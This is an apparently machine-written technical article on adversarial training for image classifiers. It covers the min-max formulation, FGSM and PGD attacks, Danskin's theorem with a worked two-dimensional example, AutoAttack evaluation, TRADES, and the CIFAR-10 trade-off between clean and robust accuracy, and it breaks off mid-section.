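# Min-max optimisation for robust model repair: adversarial search, model updates and clean accuracy

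## The min-max problem and how it is solved by alternation

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model give correct answers even when someone tampers with its inputs. An image classifier that recognises almost every photograph in a test set may fail on most of them after pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice but are chosen to fool the model. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Adversarial training searches for them while the model is still learning, corrects the model on the examples it finds, and then searches again against the corrected model. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count it among the most effective ways to train a robust network, though they add that the robustness often comes with lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The same alternation of search and correction is now also used outside image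 recognition, from the repair of control networks to the training of language models.

The mathematics is older than neural networks and comes from robust optimisation, the study of choices that have to hold up in the worst case. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found an adversarial search fast enough to run inside training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) then wrote search and training as a single optimisation problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trace the underlying idea to the statistician Abraham Wald's papers of 1939 and 1945.

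### From the average loss to the worst case

In ordinary training, a model f_θ turns an input x into a prediction, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A loss function L(f_θ(x), y) measures how badly the prediction misses the correct label y. Given N labelled examples, training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

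Gradient descent is the usual way to minimise the loss over θ. It repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples.

This objective covers only the training examples themselves. Extending it to nearby inputs first requires a perturbation set S, which contains the changes δ that an adversary may add to an input. For images, the most common choice lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or eight brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Researchers write this constraint as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is the bound, and call the set an ℓ∞ ball. The set should contain only changes that preserve the correct answer. If it is too large, the task becomes impossible. Mądry and colleagues point out that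 an adversary who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 could turn any image uniform grey.

Training against this adversary means replacing each example's loss with the highest loss that any allowed change can produce:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{δᵢ∈S} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

This is the min-max problem. The defender first chooses θ, and the adversary, who can see θ, then picks a separate δᵢ for each example. The formula appeals to Mądry and colleagues because it covers every allowed change, not just a list of known attacks. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no change in S can flip the model's answer there. But a deep network's loss is a rugged function of the input, and nobody can compute its true maximum except in fairly small networks, so a search has to approximate it.

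### The inner search: FGSM and PGD

The inner search holds the model fixed and looks for the δ that raises the loss most. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y))

Backpropagation, which computes the weight gradients used in training, can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss. FGSM uses only the signs of these numbers and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the ε limit would raise it more.

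Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are close enough to linear for the step to work, and that this linearity also explains why invisible changes do so much harm. In a linear score w·x, moving each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so at ε = 8/255 the score falls by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its shifts mostly cancel. In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs. Training on random noise left the figure at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on FGSM inputs reduced it to 17.9%.

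Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the signed step on a smaller scale. It begins at a random point of the perturbation set around the input, takes a step of size α, and moves the result back into the set if it has strayed outside:

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y)))

Π is the projection, which for an ℓ∞ ball clips each coordinate that has left the allowed range. (The search climbs the loss, but it is called descent because it descends on the negative loss.) Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow a curved loss surface, which FGSM cannot. It is also slower, since a ten-step search needs ten gradient computations before each model update. Mądry and colleagues note that one random start per visit to an example is enough, because training returns to each example many times and the search starts from a new point each time.

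### The defender's update

Once the search has produced a perturbation for every example in the batch, the defender's update is an ordinary training step on the perturbed inputs. Then the next batch arrives, and the search starts afresh against the changed model. (Goodfellow and colleagues mixed the clean examples back in at equal weight; Mądry and colleagues trained on the perturbed ones alone.)

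It is not obvious that this is the right step. The worst perturbation depends on θ, so the target shifts as the defender moves, yet the update treats the perturbation as a constant. A theorem that J. M. Danskin published in 1967 justifies it, provided the search is exact. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss at perturbation δ, and φ(θ) = max_{δ∈S} g(θ, δ) for the worst-case loss. Suppose that S is compact (for an ℓ∞ ball this holds automatically), that g is differentiable in θ, and that its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ̂ attains the maximum, then

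∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ̂)

The gradient of the worst-case loss can be computed by finding the worst perturbation δ̂, holding it fixed, and differentiating the loss with respect to θ. A small change in θ also changes the worst perturbation, but because δ̂ already maximises the loss at the current θ, the extra loss from readjusting it vanishes faster than the step in θ.

Danskin's theorem concerns a single step and does not guarantee that repeated steps converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that when each side plays its best response to the other, the alternation may fail to converge even for a linear classifier.

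### A worked example in two dimensions

A linear classifier small enough to work through by hand can illustrate both steps and the loss of clean accuracy. Let w = (2, −1), and let the classifier output +1 when w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. Point A is the input (0.5, 0.2), with label y = +1. Its margin, y(w·x), is positive exactly when the classification is correct, and here it equals 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The adversary may move each coordinate by up to 0.3, so the perturbed versions of A fill a square.

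The worst perturbation moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the first decreases and the second increases, ending at the corner (0.2, 0.5). The margin there is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, or equivalently 0.8 − 0.3·(2 + 1), so the classifier is wrong. FGSM reaches this corner in one step because it is exact for a linear classifier with logistic loss. PGD takes more steps. Starting at (0.7, 0) with steps of 0.2, it passes through (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), then overshoots to (0.1, 0.6), and the projection brings it back to (0.2, 0.5). Random guessing would rarely find a misclassified point, because such points fill only 1/144 of the square.

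The next step updates the weights to reduce the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)). One gradient step of size 1 at the perturbed point adds 0.525·(0.2, 0.5) to w, which makes the new weights about (2.105, −0.738). Neither weight has changed sign, so the worst corner is still (0.2, 0.5). The margin there is now about +0.05, so the classifier is right on the whole square around A. An ordinary step of the same size, taken at A itself, would have left the worst-case margin at about −0.04.

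We can also check Danskin's theorem with these numbers, because the worst-case loss of a linear classifier has a closed form. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write it as ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x) + c‖w‖₁)), where c is the size of the perturbation. For A, the worst-case margin is therefore 0.5w₁ + 0.2w₂ − 0.3(|w₁| + |w₂|). Its derivative at w = (2, −1) is (0.5 − 0.3, 0.2 + 0.3) = (0.2, 0.5), which is the perturbed input, so differentiating the closed form and freezing the perturbation give the same update. Feng and Paudice prove that if some linear classifier is robust on all the data, gradient descent on this loss with any constant step size ends up pointing w in the direction with the largest worst-case margin. They also show that there is no uniform bound on how long this takes.

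Point B is the input (0.25, 0.55), with label −1. The old weights gave it a score of 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, which has the correct sign. The new weights give it about +0.12, so the update that made the model robust at A also made it misclassify B without any perturbation.

A smaller step would not have avoided this in the end. To be right on the whole square around A, the weights need w₁ positive and, if w₂ is negative, |w₂| below 0.4w₁. To be right on B with w₁ positive, they need w₂ negative and |w₂| above about 0.45w₁. No pair of weights meets both conditions. The ordinary step at A would also have misclassified B, by a very small margin, but ordinary training on both points could correct that, since the old weights already classified both correctly. A classifier that can also add a constant to its score can be right on both the square around A and the point B, by answering +1 whenever the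 second coordinate is below 0.52. So part of the loss of accuracy here comes from a model too simple for the harder task, an effect that Mądry and colleagues also report for small networks. Some of the conflict remains with any model, because the squares around A and B overlap and no classifier can be right on all of both.

### Tied maxima and unfinished searches

Danskin's formula requires a single exact maximiser and a smooth loss, and deep networks seldom satisfy either condition. Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that when several perturbations tie for worst, a step against the gradient at any one of them still lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample, and the two-dimensional classifier provides another. With w = (1, 0), and point A and its bound of 0.3 unchanged, the second coordinate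 has no weight. The adversary can therefore put it anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5 without changing the loss, and every choice is an exact maximiser. Suppose the search returns (0.2, 0.5). The update moves the weights to (1 + 0.2s, 0.5s) for some positive s, and the worst-case margin falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.01s. The classifier becomes less robust however small the step is, because the update puts weight on a coordinate that the adversary previously could not use.

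The full theorem also covers ties, where g has several maximisers. The slope of φ in a direction h is then the largest value of h·∇_θ g over all the maximisers, so h is a descent direction only if it reduces g at all of them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that a step that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others. *Finding Actual Descent Directions* addresses this by combining the gradients from several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this made robustness rise faster early in training for some networks. Plain PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, two very common components, and according to the paper, current theory cannot explain why.

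A search that stops short of the worst input can also stall training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example. Let the loss be max(θx′, 0)², with x′ anywhere between −1 and 1, and start at θ = 1. The worst input is x′ = 1, where the gradient in θ is 2. But the loss is flat at x′ = 0, and if the search settles there, the gradient in θ is zero, so θ doesn't change and the worst-case loss stays at 1.

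Mądry and colleagues partly extend the argument to local maxima. A local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set around it, so the theorem applies to that smaller set, and the update lowers the loss at the adversarial example the search found. It may not lower the loss at examples the search missed. In their experiments, PGD runs from many different starts ended at similar loss values, which is some reason to think that the search seldom misses examples with much higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, but that the method seems to give good robustness in practice, at least against the perturbation set used in training.

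### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a stated attack may alter each input within a stated perturbation set. If the test set contained only A and B, the old weights would have 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and the updated weights would have 50% for both.

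A robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack used to measure it. An attack can show that a model fails on an input, but if it finds no failure, a better attack might still succeed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack leaves that bound too high, sometimes by a wide margin. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM classified 95.1% of FGSM inputs correctly but 0.0% of PGD inputs.

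Defences can also make the search fail without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to the attacker. Modified attacks could get round this obstacle.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the search stops moving. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its predictions.

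Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence, with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, scored 89.5% against the cross-entropy version of PGD alone and zero against the full ensemble.

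AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The leaderboard records each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 186 of these entries to study the downsides of robustness. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, so accuracy under AutoAttack is also an upper bound on true robust accuracy, though a much tighter one.

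### Training from scratch and repairing a trained model

The alternation works the same way whether θ starts out random or already trained, but the aims differ. Training from scratch has no earlier performance to preserve, and it uses compute for the inner search throughout. Model repair starts from a model that already does its job but violates some requirement. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines repair as modifying a trained network so that it satisfies a specification it would otherwise violate, with the secondary goal that it still performs well on its intended task. A specification pairs a set of inputs with a set of permitted outputs, and a counterexample is an input from the input set for which the network's output is not permitted.

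In these terms, the worked example was a repair. The specification was "answer +1 on the whole square around A", the corner (0.2, 0.5) was the counterexample, and the gradient step removed it. The step also made the model misclassify B, which the specification did not cover, and this is why the secondary goal should be written down. Boetius and colleagues express that goal as a performance measure, such as the training loss or the distance between the old and new parameters, and minimise it with the specification as a hard constraint.

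A verifier always finds a counterexample if one exists, so when it finds none, the network satisfies the specification. A falsifier such as PGD is faster but can miss counterexamples. If PGD finds none after a repair, the repair may be complete or the search may have been too weak.

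## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and its cost in clean accuracy

CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, provides the fullest record of how much robustness adversarial training gains and how much clean accuracy it loses. The test set has 10,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing an animal or a vehicle. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. It lists PGD training, which Mądry's group introduced in 2017, with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The top model on the leaderboard in April 2026 has 93.68% and 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million synthetic images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024).

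Robust accuracy has therefore risen by about 30 points, and most of the lost clean accuracy has been recovered. About half of the rise depended on additional real or synthetic images, since the best entries without them have a robust accuracy of about 58%.

### The first robust networks

Mądry and colleagues used a residual network, a common design for image recognition, at its original width and with layers ten times as wide. The wide version reached 95.2% clean accuracy when trained on unmodified photographs. For adversarial training, the inner search took seven PGD steps of 2/255 each within the 8/255 limit.

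Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on clean test images by 7.9 points, to 87.3%. The network correctly classified 56.1% of FGSM inputs, 50.0% of seven-step PGD inputs and 45.8% of twenty-step PGD inputs. An attacker who cannot see the network has to build the perturbations on another model and hope that they transfer. Seven-step PGD examples built on an ordinarily trained copy reduced the robust network's accuracy only slightly, to 86.0%. Examples built on a second adversarially trained copy reduced it to 64.2%.

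On the MNIST digits, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 99.2% to 98.8%. The robust network classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range.

These figures are only as reliable as the search used to obtain them. The evidence that PGD runs from different starts end at similar losses comes from five images per dataset. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss stopped rising. The final losses had no outliers on either ordinary or robust networks, but the runs did not all find the same perturbation. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the directions to them from the image were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two of these maxima but stayed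 well above the loss at a random point.

An image thus has many separate adversarial examples that are about equally harmful, and the inner search needs to find only one of them. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist where gradient search seldom reaches. The conjecture has held up fairly well for this kind of network. AutoAttack, which also includes an attack without gradients, gives 44.04% for the leaderboard entry, less than two points below the original 45.8%. (The entry's clean accuracy is slightly different too, so the two figures may not belong to exactly the same network.)

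Network size strongly affected the results of PGD training. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network, with two and four filters in its two convolutional layers, and repeatedly doubled its size. After PGD training, the small networks gave the same answer for every digit, although they classified digits accurately after ordinary training. As size increased, the worst-case loss achieved in training kept falling. A boundary that has to avoid a whole box around each training image is more complicated than one that only separates the images, and a small network cannot represent it.

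In these experiments, alternating between adversarial search and model updates steadily reduced the loss on adversarial training examples, with sharp drops whenever the learning rate was lowered. Robust accuracy on test images does not always improve as this loss falls, which a later section discusses.

### TRADES: putting a weight on robustness

PGD training offers no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived a method that does, called TRADES. They start by splitting the robust error, which is the share of inputs that some allowed perturbation can make the model get wrong:

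robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across its decision boundary. In the two-point example of the previous section, the update raised the natural error from 0 to 1/2 and lowered the boundary error from 1 to 0.

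Gradient descent cannot minimise either quantity directly, because both are counts of mistakes, which do not change smoothly with θ. With two classes, the labels are y = ±1 and the sign of a score f(x) is the model's answer. An example counts towards the natural error when f(x)·y is zero or negative. The usual remedy is to replace the count with the average of φ(f(x)·y), where φ is a smooth, decreasing function that is never negative and is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative. This average is never smaller than the natural error.

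The boundary error allows the same trick. If a perturbed input x′ lies across the boundary from x, then f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs and their product is negative, whatever the true label. The average of

max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

is therefore never smaller than the boundary error, for any positive λ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting bound on the robust error is the tightest that holds for every data distribution and every model.

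For more than two classes, they replace φ with a multi-class loss. The form in common use, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also gives, measures the change in the model's output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · max_{δ∈S} KL(p_θ(xᵢ + δ) ‖ p_θ(xᵢ)) ]

Here p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the classes, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when p and q agree and grows as they move apart. The first term trains the model on clean images, and the second penalises it for changing its prediction when the image is perturbed. The weight β, which corresponds to 1/λ in the derivation, sets the balance between the two terms.

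A large β can reduce clean accuracy because it favours less confident predictions that change little under perturbation, even when the clean image would justify more confidence. For example, if a model gives the right class a probability of 90% on a clean image and 60% on the perturbed one, with the rest going to one other class, it classifies both correctly. The ordinary loss on the clean image is only 0.11, but the KL divergence is 0.31, so at β = 6 the penalty is 1.87 and the total loss is 1.97. A model that gives the right class 70% on the clean image and 60% on the perturbed one has a total loss of only 0.49.

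The inner search also changes, from finding the perturbation that most increases the loss against the label to finding the one that moves the prediction furthest from the clean prediction. The divergence between the two predictions is smallest at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so PGD starting there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the image before the first step.

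They varied β on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, a perturbation limit of 0.031 (just under 8/255) and a twenty-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Clean accuracy falls more for each point of robust accuracy gained when β is high. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only one point and lowers clean accuracy by two. On MNIST the same range of β hardly affected clean accuracy, which stayed above 99%.

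With a larger network, TRADES at β = 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the PGD-trained network. At β = 6, its clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and its robust accuracy rose to 56.61%. AutoAttack later reduced this model's robust accuracy to 53.08%, but it also lowers the PGD-trained network's figure, and TRADES is still nine points ahead on the leaderboard.

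### More images and larger networks

The second term of the TRADES loss contains no labels, so Zhang and colleagues pointed out that unlabelled images could help estimate it. Training on additional images was the most effective improvement of the following years.

Several papers have more than one model on RobustBench, which helps separate some of the causes. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has entries for the same network trained with and without photographs from outside CIFAR-10. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used synthetic images instead of outside photographs. The networks are WideResNets (WRN). The first number in each network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to a basic version.

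| Training method or paper | Additional images | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | none | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues | none | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | none | WRN-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | photographs | WRN-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
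| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | 100 million synthetic | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 50 million synthetic | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The additional photographs raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 points with the same architecture. Network size had a smaller effect. With the additional photographs, the paper's WRN-28-10 reached 89.48% clean and 62.76% robust accuracy, and the much larger WRN-70-16 was 1.6 and 3.1 points higher.

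The quality of synthetic images matters as well as their number. In 2021, a WRN-28-10 trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 87.50% clean accuracy and 63.38% robust accuracy. In 2023, the same architecture reached 92.44% and 67.31% with only 20 million images from a better diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps.

Longer training slightly improves both clean and robust accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists two runs of the 2023 recipe with one million synthetic images. Doubling the length from 400 to 800 epochs (passes through the data) raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 91.43% and robust accuracy from 63.35% to 63.96%.

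### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 was still unsolved simply because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They trained WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, using TRADES with β = 5 and a ten-step inner search. The search made each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. Seven generators of different quality supplied the images. To these runs they fitted several formulas, of which the simplest to read is

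loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on image quality, which the researchers measured by how closely the statistics of the synthetic images match those of real ones.

As the compute budget increases, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate if the images are good. If the images are poor, more of the budget should go into the network, because further images add less. According to the fitted laws, the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained for longer on the same compute budget, reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy,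 beating the record holder on robust accuracy and nearly matching it on clean accuracy. The model with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy used a larger compute budget.

But the same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that just matching the human participants in their study would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Training their own best model took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the fitted curve by a factor of nearly a billion. It also applies to this architecture and training method. It is good evidence that scaling up the 2024 approach won't solve the benchmark, but weak evidence of what a different method could do.

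### Attack images that also fool people

The predicted ceiling suggested that some attacked images might no longer match their labels. AutoAttack had made the best model misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals.

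On average, the people did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. If we assume they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network did, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the scaling law. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named the correct class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. The rest did not clearly show any class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

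Part of the gap on this benchmark exists because the perturbation set is too large for such small images. The min-max problem assumes that no allowed change alters the correct answer, but at 8/255 this fails for roughly 7% of the test set. That share is uncertain because the study had only three human participants, all from the research team. It also depends on the network attacked, since the images were built to fool that network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so a more robust network might yield more invalid images. Even so, invalid images explain only about a quarter of the model's failures.

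### Results since the 2024 record

MeanSparse (2024), which inserts an extra operation into Bartoldson's trained network, has the highest raw AutoAttack score, at 75.28%. RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to the extra operation reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the original network. The operation had apparently obstructed the gradient search, like the defences described in the previous section.

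Other entries recover clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an accurate one. One mixture, which adjusts its reliance on each network to the input, has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy, so it beats the leaderboard's ordinary network on clean images. However, it needs two large networks and a third to mix them, and its accurate network is of a different type from the leaderboard's ordinary one.

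Huang and colleagues reached a similar clean accuracy with a single network. They reasoned that a diffusion model has to recognise an image's content through noise, so its internal activations should be fairly insensitive to small perturbations. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on the frozen activations. It withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but not the full 8/255, so adversarial training was still necessary.

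The method, diffusion representation alignment, adds a term to the TRADES loss. For each training image, the frozen diffusion model receives a slightly noisy copy, and the classifier receives the adversarial version that the inner search found. A small auxiliary network maps the classifier's internal features to the format of the diffusion model's features, and the new term lowers the loss as the two become more similar. The classifier thus learns to represent an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the original. Training takes only about 4% longer, and neither the diffusion model nor the auxiliary network is needed at test time.

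With 50 million synthetic images, the method improved a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Clean accuracy rose from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. The resulting model is 1.7 points less accurate than the leaderboard's top model under AutoAttack, but it is 1.5 points more accurate on clean images and arguably no worse a classifier overall.

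A control experiment supports the explanation. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy in the setting with one million synthetic images fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% achieved without any alignment. Learning to generate images evidently provided a benefit that training on noisy images alone did not.

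### How much clean accuracy robustness costs

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, looks for published accuracies to compare with all 186 robust models on four RobustBench tracks. It finds an ordinary model with the same architecture for 90 of them and uses the nearest available relative for another 94. For example, it compares a WRN-70-16 with an ordinary WRN-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. The remaining two have no match. A separate comparison uses the best ordinary model of any architecture, including models trained on additional data.

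Besides CIFAR-10, the tracks cover CIFAR-100, with photographs of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes. One CIFAR-10 track limits the perturbation's overall (Euclidean) length, written ℓ₂, instead of the change to each pixel. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Track | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a related architecture | Exact matches only |
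|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The comparison with the best ordinary model combines the accuracy lost to robustness with the accuracy lost by using an older or smaller architecture. The exact matches are more informative, and on CIFAR-10 they show almost the same loss as Mądry's original pair of networks, which differed by 7.9 points. The loss is much larger on CIFAR-100, though the approximate matches exaggerate it.

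The leaderboard's top model has 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on the same list. The average drop is larger, at nearly eight points, because it covers 96 models published between 2018 and 2024, including small networks and early methods. Individual gaps to a matched CIFAR-10 network range from 0.1 to 15.8 points, and recent large models are near the lower end. The top model is still 5.8 points behind the best ordinary classifier of any kind, which has 99.50%.

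The small gap between the top robust and ordinary networks probably understates how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training. The robust model trained on 300 million synthetic images that the ordinary networks in the comparison did not have. Additional images can raise clean accuracy too, so an ordinary WRN-94-16 trained on the same images might do better than 95%. That network would be the fair comparison, but *VanillaBench* found no published accuracy for an ordinary WRN-94-16 trained on any data. For now, the loss on CIFAR-10 is between one and six points for the best models, depending on how accurate one thinks the robust network could have been with ordinary training. The next section considers whether some of this loss is unavoidable.

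### Recent attempts to reduce the cost

Two recent methods are designed to recover clean accuracy without additional images. One changes which images the adversary may attack at full strength, and the other trains separate copies of the network for clean and attacked images.

*Robust Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, examined training images very close to the decision boundary, meaning those that the model classifies correctly but that an attack can flip with a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. Some earlier papers gave such images more weight in training, and others gave them less. In experiments with an 18-layer network, reducing the perturbation on these images had almost no effect on the final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing it on the remaining images made robustness much worse.

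Full-strength attacks on the boundary images therefore seem to complicate the decision boundary for no benefit. The new method attacks them with a smaller, fixed perturbation. It also adds a consistency term, which works as follows:

1. Make two altered copies of a training image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and find an adversarial version of each.
2. Blend the two adversarial versions into one image, in proportions λ and 1 − λ.
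3. Penalise the model if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

The method is meant to make the model's internal response change gradually as a perturbation grows, instead of being forced to stay fixed and then jumping. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained with the method reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD training. A WRN-28-10 reached 87.54% and 51.76%, compared with 87.49% and 50.96%. The larger network's clean gain of 0.05 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. The smaller network's robust accuracy rose by 2.7 points under ten-step PGD, but by only 1.2 points under AutoAttack.

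Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, report larger gains in clean accuracy. Their method keeps two copies of the same network. One trains on clean images and the other on PGD examples, each with its own learning rate and other settings. A third set of weights, θ_g, follows a weighted average of the two:

θ_g ← 0.999·θ_g + 0.001·(γ·θ_adv + (1 − γ)·θ_clean)

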